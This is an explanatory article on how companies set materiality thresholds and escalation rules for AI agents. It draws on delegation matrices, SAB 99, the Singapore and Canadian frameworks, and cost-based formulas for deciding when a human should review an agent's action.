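# Materiality thresholds for AI agents: which decisions an agent may take alone and which a named person must take

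## Spending authority, materiality and AI agents

A materiality threshold for an AI agent is the level of stakes above which a named person must decide before the agent may act. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as paying, sending, signing or deleting, rather than only giving answers. Stakes are the harm a wrong decision could do to finances, people, safety or legal standing. The agent acts alone unless a decision is above the threshold, in which case it stops and sends the proposed action to the named person. This step is called escalation, and the person who decides is called the approver.

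Companies have long limited what employees may spend or sign without a superior's approval, and they now have to decide how much authority to give AI agents. By July 2026, agents were already negotiating supplier contracts and closing deals, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

*Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer for the advertising trade, divides a threshold into a quantity to measure, a limit on it, and an escalation path. Most thresholds are based on the size of a single transaction, though some use a running total, a departure from a plan or a category of decision. Whoever delegates the authority sets the limit. The escalation path specifies who receives the request, how that person proves their identity, and what happens if nobody answers. Rijo's example comes from the documentation of the Ad Context Protocol, an open standard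 through which agents buy advertising. An agent working within a $50,000 campaign plan may spend up to $20,000 per transaction, a limit it cannot change. It proposes a $25,000 purchase of television advertising, and a second program, which checks each proposal against the plan, flags the excess. A person reviews the purchase and approves it on condition that delivery is reported weekly, not only at the end. The approval, the approver and the condition are recorded for audit.

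### The delegation matrix

A delegation matrix is a table showing who in an organisation may approve each kind of decision, and up to what limit. Typically, the rows list kinds of decision, such as buying goods, authorising travel or writing off a debt, and the columns list job levels, from junior staff to the head of the organisation. Each cell contains a monetary limit or a restriction, or is left blank.

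The Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Supporting Notes* (2020) explain a spending authority matrix that is in use. Five of its levels are for posts responsible for a budget. Four more are for specialists, in fields such as contracting or information technology, who approve transactions in their own field on a manager's behalf. An "F" means full authority within an approved budget, an "R" means authority with further restrictions, and a blank means no authority. Administrative staff can start a purchase of goods or services only up to $1,000.

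The service's *Delegation of Authorities* sets out a separate table that assigns posts to levels. A signature record links each post to its current holder, and nobody may sign until that record is active and they have completed the required training. Because the chart does not list individuals, it can stay the same when staff change, while the table and signature record still identify one person on any given day.

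Figures in private companies can be far higher. One member of NeuGroup, a network for corporate finance staff, reported that the chief financial officer must approve any commitment to an outside party over $2.5 million, and the chief executive anything over $20 million. At another member's company, vice-presidents outside finance have authority up to $250,000.

Firms do this partly to prevent fraud and error. The Canadian prosecutors require different people to issue a contract, certify that the supplier has performed, and release the money, and the same person may never do the last two. They also bar anyone from approving a transaction they would benefit from or passing their authority on to a subordinate. Under the University of Toronto's *Delegation of Authority* rules, a manager can delegate the power to approve but remains responsible, and must keep enough control to fulfil that responsibility.

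The other purpose is to save senior people's attention. *Shop Management* (Taylor, 1911) describes a company head "fairly swamped" by incoming paper, who initials every letter and report in the belief that this keeps him close to the business. Taylor's remedy was the "exception principle". An assistant first goes through summaries of the work and marks anything especially good or bad compared with past averages or the standard. The manager reads those exceptions in a few minutes and has the rest of the day for "broader lines of policy" and for judging the people under him.

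A spending limit is a crude way to catch exceptions in Taylor's sense, because it uses the size of a payment as a proxy for how unusual it is. A payment of ordinary size to an unknown supplier is an exception, but a limit on amounts alone will let it through.

Governments have written such ceilings into law. Rijo traces the US version to a 1994 act that let federal officials make purchases below $2,500 without competitive quotes. Inflation adjustments have since raised the limit to $15,000.

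### Materiality in accounting

The word "materiality" comes from accounting and auditing, where it is used to decide which errors matter. Information is material if it could change the decision of a reasonable person who relies on the accounts. Under the US Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available.

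That test calls for judgement, and accountants under time pressure like a number. Many settled on 5% and treated any item misstated by less than that as immaterial, unless it involved something egregious such as theft by senior management. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, addressed this practice in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99) in 1999. In their example, a company's errors together overstate its net income by 4%, and management and the auditor conclude that the accounts can stand because no item is misstated by more than 5%. The staff rejected that reasoning. They accepted a percentage as a first step, but wrote that exclusive reliance on one "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

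They reasoned that readers of accounts weigh more than the size of an error. A small misstatement may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, triggers a bonus for management, or conceals an unlawful transaction or a breach of a loan agreement. For example, suppose a lender can recall its loan if annual profit falls below $10 million, and the company reports $10.05 million when the true figure is $9.95 million. The error is about 1%, well within the rule of thumb, but any investor would want to know about it.

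A fixed percentage is also easy to exploit, because anyone who knows the line is at 5% can stop at 4.9%. When the SEC released the bulletin, it said companies were increasingly using "immaterial" adjustments to manage their reported earnings. The bulletin therefore warns against assuming that small intentional misstatements are immaterial, and it has auditors weigh errors both individually and together. Considering small amounts together also matters when an agent makes many small payments.

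SAB 99 gives the views of the SEC's staff and is not a Commission rule. Its text in the Federal Register (1999) adds that it is not definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts. Applying it to AI agents is a loose analogy, because an accountant asks whether a fact would change a reader's mind, while a company with an agent asks whether a mistake would do enough harm that a person should decide first. The company can still borrow the method of combining a number, as a first filter, with a list of things that matter at any size. In a delegation matrix, that list consists of reserved decisions, the kinds of decision kept for a person whatever the amount.

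### What an agent can do, may do and works out for itself

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is no consensus on what defines an AI agent. Agents typically plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. In the agents that companies are now adopting, a language model plans and uses tools, for example to search a database, change a record or make a payment.

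An AI agent's capability, authority and autonomy are easily confused. Capability is what its tools and access technically let it do. Authority is what someone entitled to give permission has allowed it to do. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) defines autonomy as the degree to which the agent determines how to pursue an objective, sets its own sub-goals and acts without real-time human direction. A payroll program that transfers millions every month by a fixed script has great authority but almost no autonomy. A research agent that chooses its own leads on the web for a week may be highly autonomous without having permission to spend money.

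An agent's capability can exceed its authority. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, observe that people in organisations mostly understand that being able to do something is not permission to do it. Software needs access controls and checks to enforce that distinction, and without them, they write, systems "act to the limits of what they can do". IMDA combines capability and authority in the term "action-space", meaning the range of actions open to an agent given its tools and its permissions on them. The combined term is convenient as long as the permissions match exactly what the company meant, but they often won't. For example, an agent with credentials for the company's bank account is capable of paying out the whole balance, even if its written instructions only authorise payments of up to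 €2,500. IMDA therefore prefers controls in the system itself to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget".

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) argue in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that decisions about what to delegate, under what oversight, and how control returns to people end up buried in prompts and tool settings. They propose that teams write these decisions down as requirements, with tiers of authority, before building anything.

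The World Economic Forum compares deploying an agent to hiring an employee. In both cases, the company assesses abilities, assigns duties, grants access and widens the scope as trust grows. The Forum also notes that, unlike an employee, an agent has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to protect. Bucci and Lu add that a human delegate who is unsure of a limit can interpret it, ask, or decline to act. An agent can also be built to ask, but the company has to specify when it should.

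Approving one action does not increase an agent's authority for the next. *Provable Authority* (2026), a technical proposal for checking who may authorise what, gives the example of an agent that prepares a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, far more than it may execute alone. Two authorised people approve that exact payment, and the system issues a single-use permission. The agent's standing limits of $5,000 and $25,000 do not change.

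A limit need not be a sum of money at all. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) starts from the observation that institutions already delegate by approving rules, not every individual action, and puts the idea in mathematical form. Each action *a* gets a severity or materiality score *R(a)*. The agent may go ahead only if

Pr(*a* meets all the conditions of the delegation) ≥ α(*R(a)*),

where the conditions concern meaning, evidence, procedure and institutional rules, and the required probability α never falls as *R* rises. The more serious the action, the surer the system must be that it is in order. An ordinary spending limit is the blunt case in which, above a certain amount, no degree of certainty is enough. The bluntness has an advantage: anyone can read the sum on an invoice, whereas somebody has to estimate the probability, and the estimate may be wrong.

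### Four levels of human involvement

IMDA distinguishes four arrangements between a person and an agent:

1. *Agent proposes, human operates.* The person reviews and approves every action.
2. *Agent and human collaborate.* The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as before it writes to a database or makes a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
3. *Agent operates, human approves.* The agent works alone until something fails or it reaches a critical step, such as wiping a database or a payment "above a predefined amount", and only then needs approval.
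4. *Agent operates, human observes.* The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

The materiality threshold appears, almost by name, at the third level. In practice, one agent can operate at several levels at once, because a company may want to approve every contract the agent drafts but none of its stationery orders. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale, which is the same problem Taylor's swamped manager faced.

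Some companies grade the whole agent instead. The medicines maker MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest levels go through a light approval process, those in the middle through an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels through an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing. Such a scheme determines which agents the company will run, but a delegation matrix is needed to specify which of an agent's decisions must go to a person.

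The Singapore framework is a guide to emerging practice and will change. In October 2026 the government said it was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for increasingly autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

### An invented example

Imagine a European medicines maker whose AI agent handles purchasing, supplier contracts, shift rosters and batch paperwork. The company and all its figures are invented. Its delegation matrix for the agent looks like this:

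| Decision (invented example) | What the agent may do alone | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a supplier | Pay up to €2,500 | Purchasing manager up to €50,000; finance director above that |
| Agreeing a contract on non-standard terms | Nothing | Head of legal |
| Disciplining an employee | Nothing | Personnel manager |
| Releasing a batch of medicine | Nothing | Qualified Person |
| Changing the shift roster | Make any change | Nobody |

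An invoice for €900 of laboratory gloves needs no human approval. One for €7,000 needs approval from the purchasing manager, and one for €64,000 needs approval from the finance director. The €2,500 threshold for human approval comes from comparing the cost of a review with the loss it can be expected to prevent.

The three middle rows are reserved decisions and carry no amounts. The agent may gather the documents for them but may not decide. One of these rows is required by law, because European medicines law says a specialist called the Qualified Person must certify each batch before it goes on sale. Roster changes also carry no amount, but the company leaves them entirely to the agent because it assumes little can go wrong.

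## Measuring what is at stake in a decision

The medicines maker's €2,500 limit is based only on the invoice amount. To set limits for contracts, rosters or batch records as well, the company has to estimate how much harm a wrong decision could do and how likely somebody is to notice and undo it in time.

### Eight factors

The harm a mistake could do depends on the money involved, the number of people affected, the legal effect, the risk to physical safety and the sensitivity of the data. The company can prevent more of that harm when the decision is easier to reverse, more time is available and an independent check is more likely.

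Money is the easiest stake to read off a document, but the relevant figure is the possible loss, which may be much larger than the first payment. If an agent signs up for a cleaning service at €900 a month with a 24-month minimum term, it has committed the company to €21,600.

The same action can affect one person or many. Moving one packer to a later shift affects only that packer, but making the same edit to the night shift template might affect 120 people and takes the agent no more effort.

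A decision has legal effect if it creates, changes or ends someone's rights or duties. An agent that writes "we accept your revised terms" to a supplier may bind the company to a contract even though no money has moved. Separate legal tests apply to decisions about individual employees.

The price of a decision is often a poor measure of its risk to physical safety. For example, an agent might enter a storage temperature of 25°C in the batch record for a medicine that must stay between 2°C and 8°C. The entry costs nothing, but patients may receive spoiled medicine.

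Sensitive data can leak through ordinary tasks. For example, an agent might send a temporary-staff agency the version of a shift roster that lists reasons for absence. IMDA adds that the risk grows if the agent has persistent memory that can carry such data from one session to the next.

Reversibility covers whether the company can undo an action, how fast, and at what cost. The agent can restore a cancelled meeting in seconds, but it cannot recall an email that told a supplier the company's maximum price. IMDA notes that changes become hard to reverse once they trigger further obligations, as a sale or a contract does.

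Urgency can be a reason to let the agent act or a reason to stop it. If a refrigerated lorry breaks down with €400,000 of vaccine on board, the agent may have to hire a replacement for €1,800 before it can reach a manager. But fraudsters also use deadlines to hurry people past checks, so urgency that comes only from the other party should make a decision count as higher-stakes.

Finally, results differ in whether someone can check them without relying on the agent. Warehouse staff can count the boxes in a delivery, but if the agent reports that a supplier refused to lower its price further, a manager can confirm this only by reading the exchange or asking the supplier.

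### Four instruments

IMDA's framework treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the field tolerates, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, the range of actions it can take, and how reversible those actions are. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to untrusted outside material, and dependence on a vendor whose product the company cannot inspect. The framework assigns no points or weights to these factors. A company that works through them judges whether an agent suits the job at all.

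For individual actions, IMDA suggests four triggers for human approval:

- *High stakes*, such as editing sensitive data or doing something that may create a liability.
- *Irreversible*, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- *Atypical*, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- *User-defined*, such as a purchase above an amount that the user has chosen.

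Any one of these triggers is enough to send a decision to a person. The trigger for atypical behaviour would catch the payment to an unknown supplier that a spending limit allows. The trigger for irreversible actions needs interpretation, because read strictly it would send every payment to a person, including €900 for laboratory gloves. The medicines maker can reasonably treat a payment to a long-standing supplier as reversible in practice, because the supplier will credit a mistake against the next invoice.

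Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued its Guidelines on AI Risk Management for banks, insurers and other financial firms on 7 October 2026, as Tan reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the requirements on oversight and risk management start in October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls for AI systems start a year later. The Guidelines cover AI agents, but MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance agents need.

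The consultation draft of November 2025 asked each firm to assess the "risk materiality" of every use of AI. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, a law firm's summary of the draft, lists three factors. Impact is what a failure would do to the firm, its customers and others. Complexity depends on the technology, the application and the data. Reliance depends on how much autonomy the system has and how closely people oversee the process. The resulting rating determines how much testing and explanation the use requires, but not which transactions need a signature.

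Canada's federal government uses points to score the risk of automated systems. Before a department uses an automated system for decisions about the public, it must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions. The risk answers can add up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the kind of decision. The total, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%.

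The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* bases its requirements for human involvement and approval on those levels. It describes Level I decisions as having little impact, usually reversible and brief, and Level IV decisions as often having "irreversible and perpetual" effects. In the directive's 2023 version, a system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Before it may run, a Level III system also needs approval from the department's deputy head, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

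The Singapore draft and the Canadian tool both let precautions lower the rating, which complicates setting a threshold. A Canadian department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points for precautions gets 15% off its risk score. A system with 90 risk points (53%, Level III) then falls to 76.5 points (45%, Level II), where no person has to decide. Under the Singapore draft, a bank that adds a human reviewer reduces its reliance on the system, which may lower its rating. If the bank then cites the lower rating as a reason to drop the reviewer, its reasoning is circular. A company that wants to know whether a decision needs a reviewer should rate the decision as if it had no reviewer.

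A fourth scheme comes from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR). Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, sort decisions by risk and by ambiguity, which means how clearly the data determine the answer. This gives four types:

- *Routine* decisions are clear and low in risk, and the company automates them.
- *Consequential* decisions are clear but costly to get wrong. The company sets guardrails, and people monitor the results and handle exceptions.
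- *Exploratory* decisions are ambiguous but low in risk. People and AI work on them together.
- *Strategic* decisions are ambiguous and high in risk. People lead, with AI in support.

The main case is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026. Its agents handle a routine task, writing database queries that select customers for a marketing campaign. They also handle tasks that count as consequential, upgrading customers' plans and opening support tickets. The company judged that having people answer every customer question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. Balancing demand and capacity in the network is strategic, so an agent analyses the data and recommends how to manage power use, but people decide.

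Under IMDA's triggers, a person would review a high-stakes action, whereas the matrix from Sebastian and colleagues allows automation if the right answer is clear enough to write down as rules. Their position is plausible for a plan upgrade, where software can compare the price charged with the published price. It is less safe where the data are clear but false, as with a forged invoice. The evidence for the matrix is also thin. It comes from thirty interviews with executives at nine companies, and the briefing does not measure whether firms that use the matrix make fewer costly mistakes.

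The four schemes do not all rate the same thing, so a company cannot simply swap one for another:

| Scheme | What it rates | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | A use of an agent, and single actions | Impact and likelihood factors; four triggers | A judgement on suitability; a list of actions that need approval |
| MAS draft, as described by Hogan Lovells | Each use of AI in a financial firm | Impact, complexity, reliance | A materiality rating that guides the controls |
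| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | An automated system for government decisions | Answers to 106 questions | Level I to IV; a person decides at III and IV |
| Sebastian and colleagues | A kind of business decision | Ambiguity and risk | One of four types, each with its own division of work |

A delegation matrix needs ratings for kinds of decision, and sometimes for a single proposed action.

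### Scores and vetoes

A company can combine several factors in two basic ways. It can add up points and escalate a decision when the total exceeds a certain number, or it can escalate whenever any single factor is serious enough.

Adding up scores can hide a grave factor. In the Canadian tool, a system with full marks for impact and none elsewhere would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which puts it at Level II, where no person has to decide. A real system like this would surely score points elsewhere too, but it would need about 35 more to reach Level III. The questions about data also carry more points in total than the questions about impact.

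The same thing happens on a smaller scale at the medicines maker. Suppose the company rates each decision from 0 to 5 on the eight factors and sends it to a manager if the total is at least 15 out of 40. The agent wants to order cheaper gloves for two technicians who weigh a toxic ingredient, but the ingredient soaks through these gloves. The order scores 5 for safety and 6 across the other seven factors, for a total of 11. A training course for warehouse staff scores 2 on every factor, for a total of 16. The manager therefore reviews the course, while the agent can order the gloves alone. Averaging the scores still ranks the course higher, at 2.0 compared with 1.4 for the gloves.

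Changing the weights helps less than one might expect. Let each factor have a score *xᵢ* between 0 and 1 and a weight *wᵢ*, with the weights adding up to 1. The company escalates if

Σ *wᵢxᵢ* ≥ *t*.

A factor at its maximum, with all others at zero, contributes *wᵢ*, so it can trigger escalation alone only if *wᵢ* ≥ *t*. Because the weights add up to 1, at most 1/*t* factors can do this. With a threshold of 50%, the limit is two factors, and if two reach it, the other six have zero weight. For each of the eight factors to trigger escalation alone, the company would have to lower the threshold to 12.5%. A decision with a trivial score of 1 out of 5 on five factors would then also go to a person.

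A veto rule avoids this by looking only at the highest score:

max(*xᵢ*) ≥ *v*.

With the veto set at 4 out of 5, the glove order goes to a manager and the course does not. A veto is preferable for grave harms because the factors do not offset one another. The glove order involves no personal data and little money, but neither fact makes the technicians any safer. One New Zealand has a rule of this kind. Sebastian and colleagues report that its leaders decided the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and the company uses this constraint to decide which customer interactions need a person.

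Vetoes have drawbacks too. A decision that scores 3 on each of eight factors totals 24 points and probably deserves a person's attention, yet it passes a veto set at 4. Adding vetoes also increases false alarms. If each of eight vetoes fires on 5% of decisions, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, of all decisions go to a person. In practice the vetoes would overlap and the share would be lower, but a company that adds a veto after every incident can still overwhelm its managers.

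Scoring also ensures that two officials who give the same answers get the same total, and an auditor can trace that total back to each answer. Canadian departments must publish their results, and a World Privacy Forum article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who uses them to understand the systems that affect his clients. An organisation can also correct its scoring method openly, as the Canadian government has done several times.

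However, this consistency depends on the answers. Murphy and Matthews (2026) observe in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that organisations rely heavily on subjective scores for likelihood and impact. If one manager rates a contract dispute 2 and another rates it 4, adding up the scores correctly does not settle who is right, but it does leave a record of where they disagree.

The medicines maker can use both methods, much as SAB 99 does for errors in accounts. It can escalate a decision if any factor reaches 4, to guard against a single grave harm, or if the total reaches 15, to catch several moderate ones.

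### Three decisions worth €2,000

The agent now proposes three actions. Each is worth €2,000, so the €2,500 limit alone would let all of them through.

| Proposed action (invented example) | Possible loss | Main concern | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder filters from a regular supplier | €2,000 at most | None | The agent |
| Refund a penalty for late delivery | €40,000 | Legal effect | Purchasing manager |
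| Pay an invoice to a supplier's new bank account | €62,000 | Reversibility, independent check | Finance director |

The company has used the filter supplier for six years and can return the filters for full credit within 14 days. Even a completely wrong order would cost little, and warehouse staff would notice the mistake on delivery.

The refund concerns €2,000 that the company withheld from a packaging supplier after a late delivery. The supplier blames a strike, and the contract does not say whether strikes excuse delay. Twenty suppliers have the same clause and a similar penalty. If the company grants the refund, all twenty may ask for the same treatment. Agreeing to them all would cost €40,000, which is within the purchasing manager's €50,000 limit. The decision is highly ambiguous in the CISR matrix because the data do not determine the answer.

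An agent may receive a notice that a supplier paid about €30,000 a month has changed its bank account. If the notice is forged and the agent updates the supplier's record, payments will keep going to the wrong account. The real supplier might take two months to complain, and by then about €60,000 would be gone, with little hope of recovery. The finance director must therefore make the decision, after someone has called the supplier on a number already on file. Ambiguity would be a poor test of whether to escalate this decision, because the notice states the new account number clearly.

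The price is the same in all three cases, but the other consequences of a mistake by the agent differ. Somebody has to assess those consequences, and the agent may not be the right one to do it.

### Who does the rating

Companies can rate types of decisions in advance. Dayos, an automation company and one of IMDA's case studies, did this before it let an agent handle its internal IT requests. It scored every type of request on the severity of a mistake, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into a tier that the agent handles without an engineer. Another 30%, such as fixes to the links between systems, need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

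People at Dayos set the tiers, but the agent judges how urgent and complex each incoming request is. If it mistakes a security change for a password reset, it can handle the change as a password reset, even if people rated both carefully. Every two weeks, a designated reviewer at Dayos audits a cross-section of the agent's work in the lowest tier, because Dayos considers every action in that tier reversible.

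That reasoning is sound for a password but weaker for access requests, which Dayos puts in the same tier. The company can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it cannot undo two weeks in which someone read confidential files. The person who made the request also has no reason to complain about receiving too much access.

When an agent rates its own action, the misunderstanding that makes the action wrong can also make the rating wrong. If a forged letter persuades the agent that a bank account is genuine, the agent will propose the payment and call it routine, so the rating fails when the company needs it. People's ratings of their own decisions can also be unreliable. A manager who wants an order to go through quickly has a motive to describe it as ordinary, and a Canadian department fills in the questionnaire about its own project.

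There are several ways to make self-rating safer. The company can base the rating on facts that the agent cannot change, such as the amount in the payment file, the age of the supplier's record, or whether the account number matches the one on file. Separate software can then apply the rule. The agent may still contribute, since it might notice something odd in a letter that no fixed rule covers, but its own rating should only be able to raise the level:

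final level = max(level from fixed rules, level from the agent).

Missing information should also raise the level. The Canadian tool does the opposite by having officials choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. This lets them continue with the form, but a department that knows less about its system can get a lower score. If the medicines maker does not know who owns a bank account, it should treat the payment as high-stakes until somebody finds out.

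The company can test the ratings by having a person re-rate a random sample of the decisions that the agent rated low. The sample has to be fairly large. If 2% of those decisions are misrated, a reviewer who checks 50 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of finding at least one, and a reviewer who checks 150 has a 95% chance.

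## Calculating where the limit should lie

The medicines maker could have copied its €2,500 limit from another firm's delegation matrix. Instead, it calculates the limit from its own figures.

### The break-even amount

Suppose the agent's proposed action is wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong action that goes ahead costs the company *L*. A review costs *c*, mostly in the reviewer's time, and the reviewer stops a share *d* of the wrong actions (the catch rate).

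If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *pL*. If a person reviews the action first, the company pays *c* and still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average, because some errors get past the reviewer. The review is worth its cost when

*p · d · L* > *c*.

The two sides are equal at the break-even amount, *L*\* = *c*/(*pd*).

The company checks 1,000 past invoices and finds 10 that it should not have paid, so *p* is 1%. A review takes the purchasing manager 20 minutes at €60 an hour, so *c* is €20. The manager's reviews stop 80% of the wrong payments. The break-even amount is then 20/(0.01 × 0.8) = €2,500. Reviewing the €900 invoice for gloves would prevent an expected loss of €7.20, less than the review costs, while reviewing the €7,000 invoice would prevent an expected loss of €56.

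Reviewers also stop good actions. If the manager wrongly stops a correct payment with probability *f*, and each such delay costs *b* in late fees and annoyed suppliers, the company should escalate when

*p · d · L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *b*.

With *f* at 5% and *b* at €100, the right-hand side rises from €20 to €24.95 and the break-even amount to about €3,120.

In this version the agent is right about 99% of invoices. The manager misses a fifth of the wrong ones and stops a twentieth of the good ones, and so is right about 95%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a paper on when an automated classifier should hand cases to a person, proves that handing cases over raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on those cases. Asking the manager never passes that test, but it still saves money on large invoices, because a missed error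 costs thousands of euros and a false alarm costs €100.

The €2,500 figure is a rough estimate. Ten errors in 1,000 invoices are consistent with a true error rate of about 0.5% to 1.8%, which puts the break-even amount between roughly €1,400 and €5,200. The calculation also assumes that the company loses the whole sum whenever a payment is wrong; if it usually recovers half, the limit doubles.

A single limit also relies on an average error rate, even though some invoices are much more likely to be wrong than others. Suppose one invoice in six comes from a new supplier, and 5% of those are wrong, compared with 0.2% of invoices from regular suppliers. The overall error rate is still 1%, but the break-even amount is €500 for new suppliers and €12,500 for regular ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software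 that reads financial documents, and concludes that one threshold for every field on a form is generally not optimal, because the fields differ in what an error costs and in how well people check them.

The same arithmetic can set the next higher limit. If the finance director would catch 90% of wrong payments instead of the manager's 80%, but a review by the director costs €70 instead of €20, the company spends an extra €50 to catch 10 percentage points more of the wrong payments. That is worthwhile for payments above 50/(0.01 × 0.1) = €50,000, which is where the manager's authority ends in the company's matrix.

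A review also costs more than the reviewer's wages. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of offices where people check AI drafts, adds the delay each review causes for everything behind it in the queue. A manager with no other work waiting can reasonably check a €2,600 invoice, but the same check at the end of the month may hold up forty others. If there is time for only a fixed number of reviews, the lowest-cost policy in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* takes the cases with the largest expected saving first and stops when the saving reaches zero. At the medicines maker, reviewing a €3,000 invoice from a new supplier saves €100 on average after the cost of the review, while reviewing a €10,000 invoice from a regular supplier loses €4.

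### A poor reviewer raises the limit

The break-even amount rises as the catch rate falls, because the catch rate is in the denominator of the formula. If the manager stops only 13.6% of wrong payments, the break-even amount rises from €2,500 to about €14,700. This increase alone is not a reason for a company with bad reviewers to give its agent more freedom.

The formula only compares this particular review with no review at all. The expected costs of a €10,000 payment show what it leaves out:

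| How the company handles a €10,000 payment (invented example) | Cost of the check | Expected remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | €0 | €100 | €100 |
| Reviewer who catches 13.6% | €20 | €86.40 | €106.40 |
| Reviewer who catches 80% | €20 | €20 | €40 |
| Software check that catches 50% | €1 | €50 | €51 |

Dropping the poor review saves €6.40 per payment, while repairing it saves €66.40. Even a simple program that matches the invoice to the order and the delivery note does much better than the poor reviewer or the unsupervised agent. When a low catch rate causes a high break-even amount, the company therefore has reason to improve the review or find another safeguard. The company can justify a higher limit when *p* falls, since the agent then makes fewer mistakes.

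Lowering the limit can reduce the catch rate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as escalations pile up, so the best threshold depends on how many cases it sends to the reviewer. If the medicines maker halves its limit after a bad payment, the manager has more invoices to check and may check each one less well. The company would then need to recalculate with a lower *d*, which would give a limit higher than the original.

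### Rejecting, deferring and passing problems upward

The break-even rule is an old idea in pattern recognition, where a program that reads handwriting, for example, may reject a character and leave it to a clerk. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting cases and how the error rate depends on the rejection rate. In terms of cost, the program should reject a case when its probability of error exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. This is the break-even rule with a perfect reviewer, since *p* > *c*/*L* is equivalent to *pL* > *c*.

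Chow's rule is optimal only if the program has the true probabilities, but in practice it estimates them from data. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), the rule is then no longer appropriate, and designers do better to choose the threshold from the rates of right and wrong answers they observe. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a different threshold for each class of case, and reports a better balance of errors and rejections on satellite and other remote-sensing images. The separate limits for new and regular suppliers use the same approach.

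Chow's rule also assigns every rejection the same penalty, whoever receives it. Work on "learning to defer" takes account of who will receive the case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together from samples of an expert's past decisions: a classifier that predicts the answer, and a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert should handle the case. If all mistakes are equally serious, the best rejector hands over the case whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier, as *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) sets out. A purchasing manager may know the packaging trade well and software licences hardly at all. An agent that is 90% sure about both should send this manager the packaging contract and find somebody else for the licence. The 2026 paper also addresses how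 experts change over time, since a rejector trained on a manager's decisions from last year may misjudge that manager this year.

In economics, *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) reaches a similar structure by modelling a company in which it is costly to match each problem with someone who knows the answer. The efficient arrangement is a hierarchy in which production workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and specialists above them deal with the exceptional or harder ones. This explains why it makes sense for the agent to pay routine invoices while the finance director sees only a few. But Garicano's workers pass a problem upward because they recognise that they cannot solve it. An agent that believes a forged invoice has no reason to pass it upward, so the company also needs a trigger that does not depend on the agent's judgement, such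 as the amount.

### When errors spread

The break-even rule treats each action separately. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a model for cases where one mistake leads to others. In their example, an agent misreads a vendor's web page and places forty wrong orders before anyone looks. The company chooses *a*, the share of actions that the agent takes without review, and the expected cost per action is

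*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*).

The first term is the cost of reviewing the remaining actions. In the second, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, or *pL* in the earlier notation, and *β* measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. To find the cheapest share, set the derivative to zero:

−*c* + *h* + 2*hβa* = 0, so *a*\* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*hβ*).

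If errors do not spread, *β* is zero and there is no such middle point. The company reviews everything when *h* > *c* and nothing when *h* < *c*, which is the break-even rule. If errors do spread, some review can be worthwhile even when *h* is below *c*. With *β* = 1.5 and harm at 80% of the review cost, the agent should act alone in only 8% of cases. Once *h* exceeds *c*, it should never act alone.

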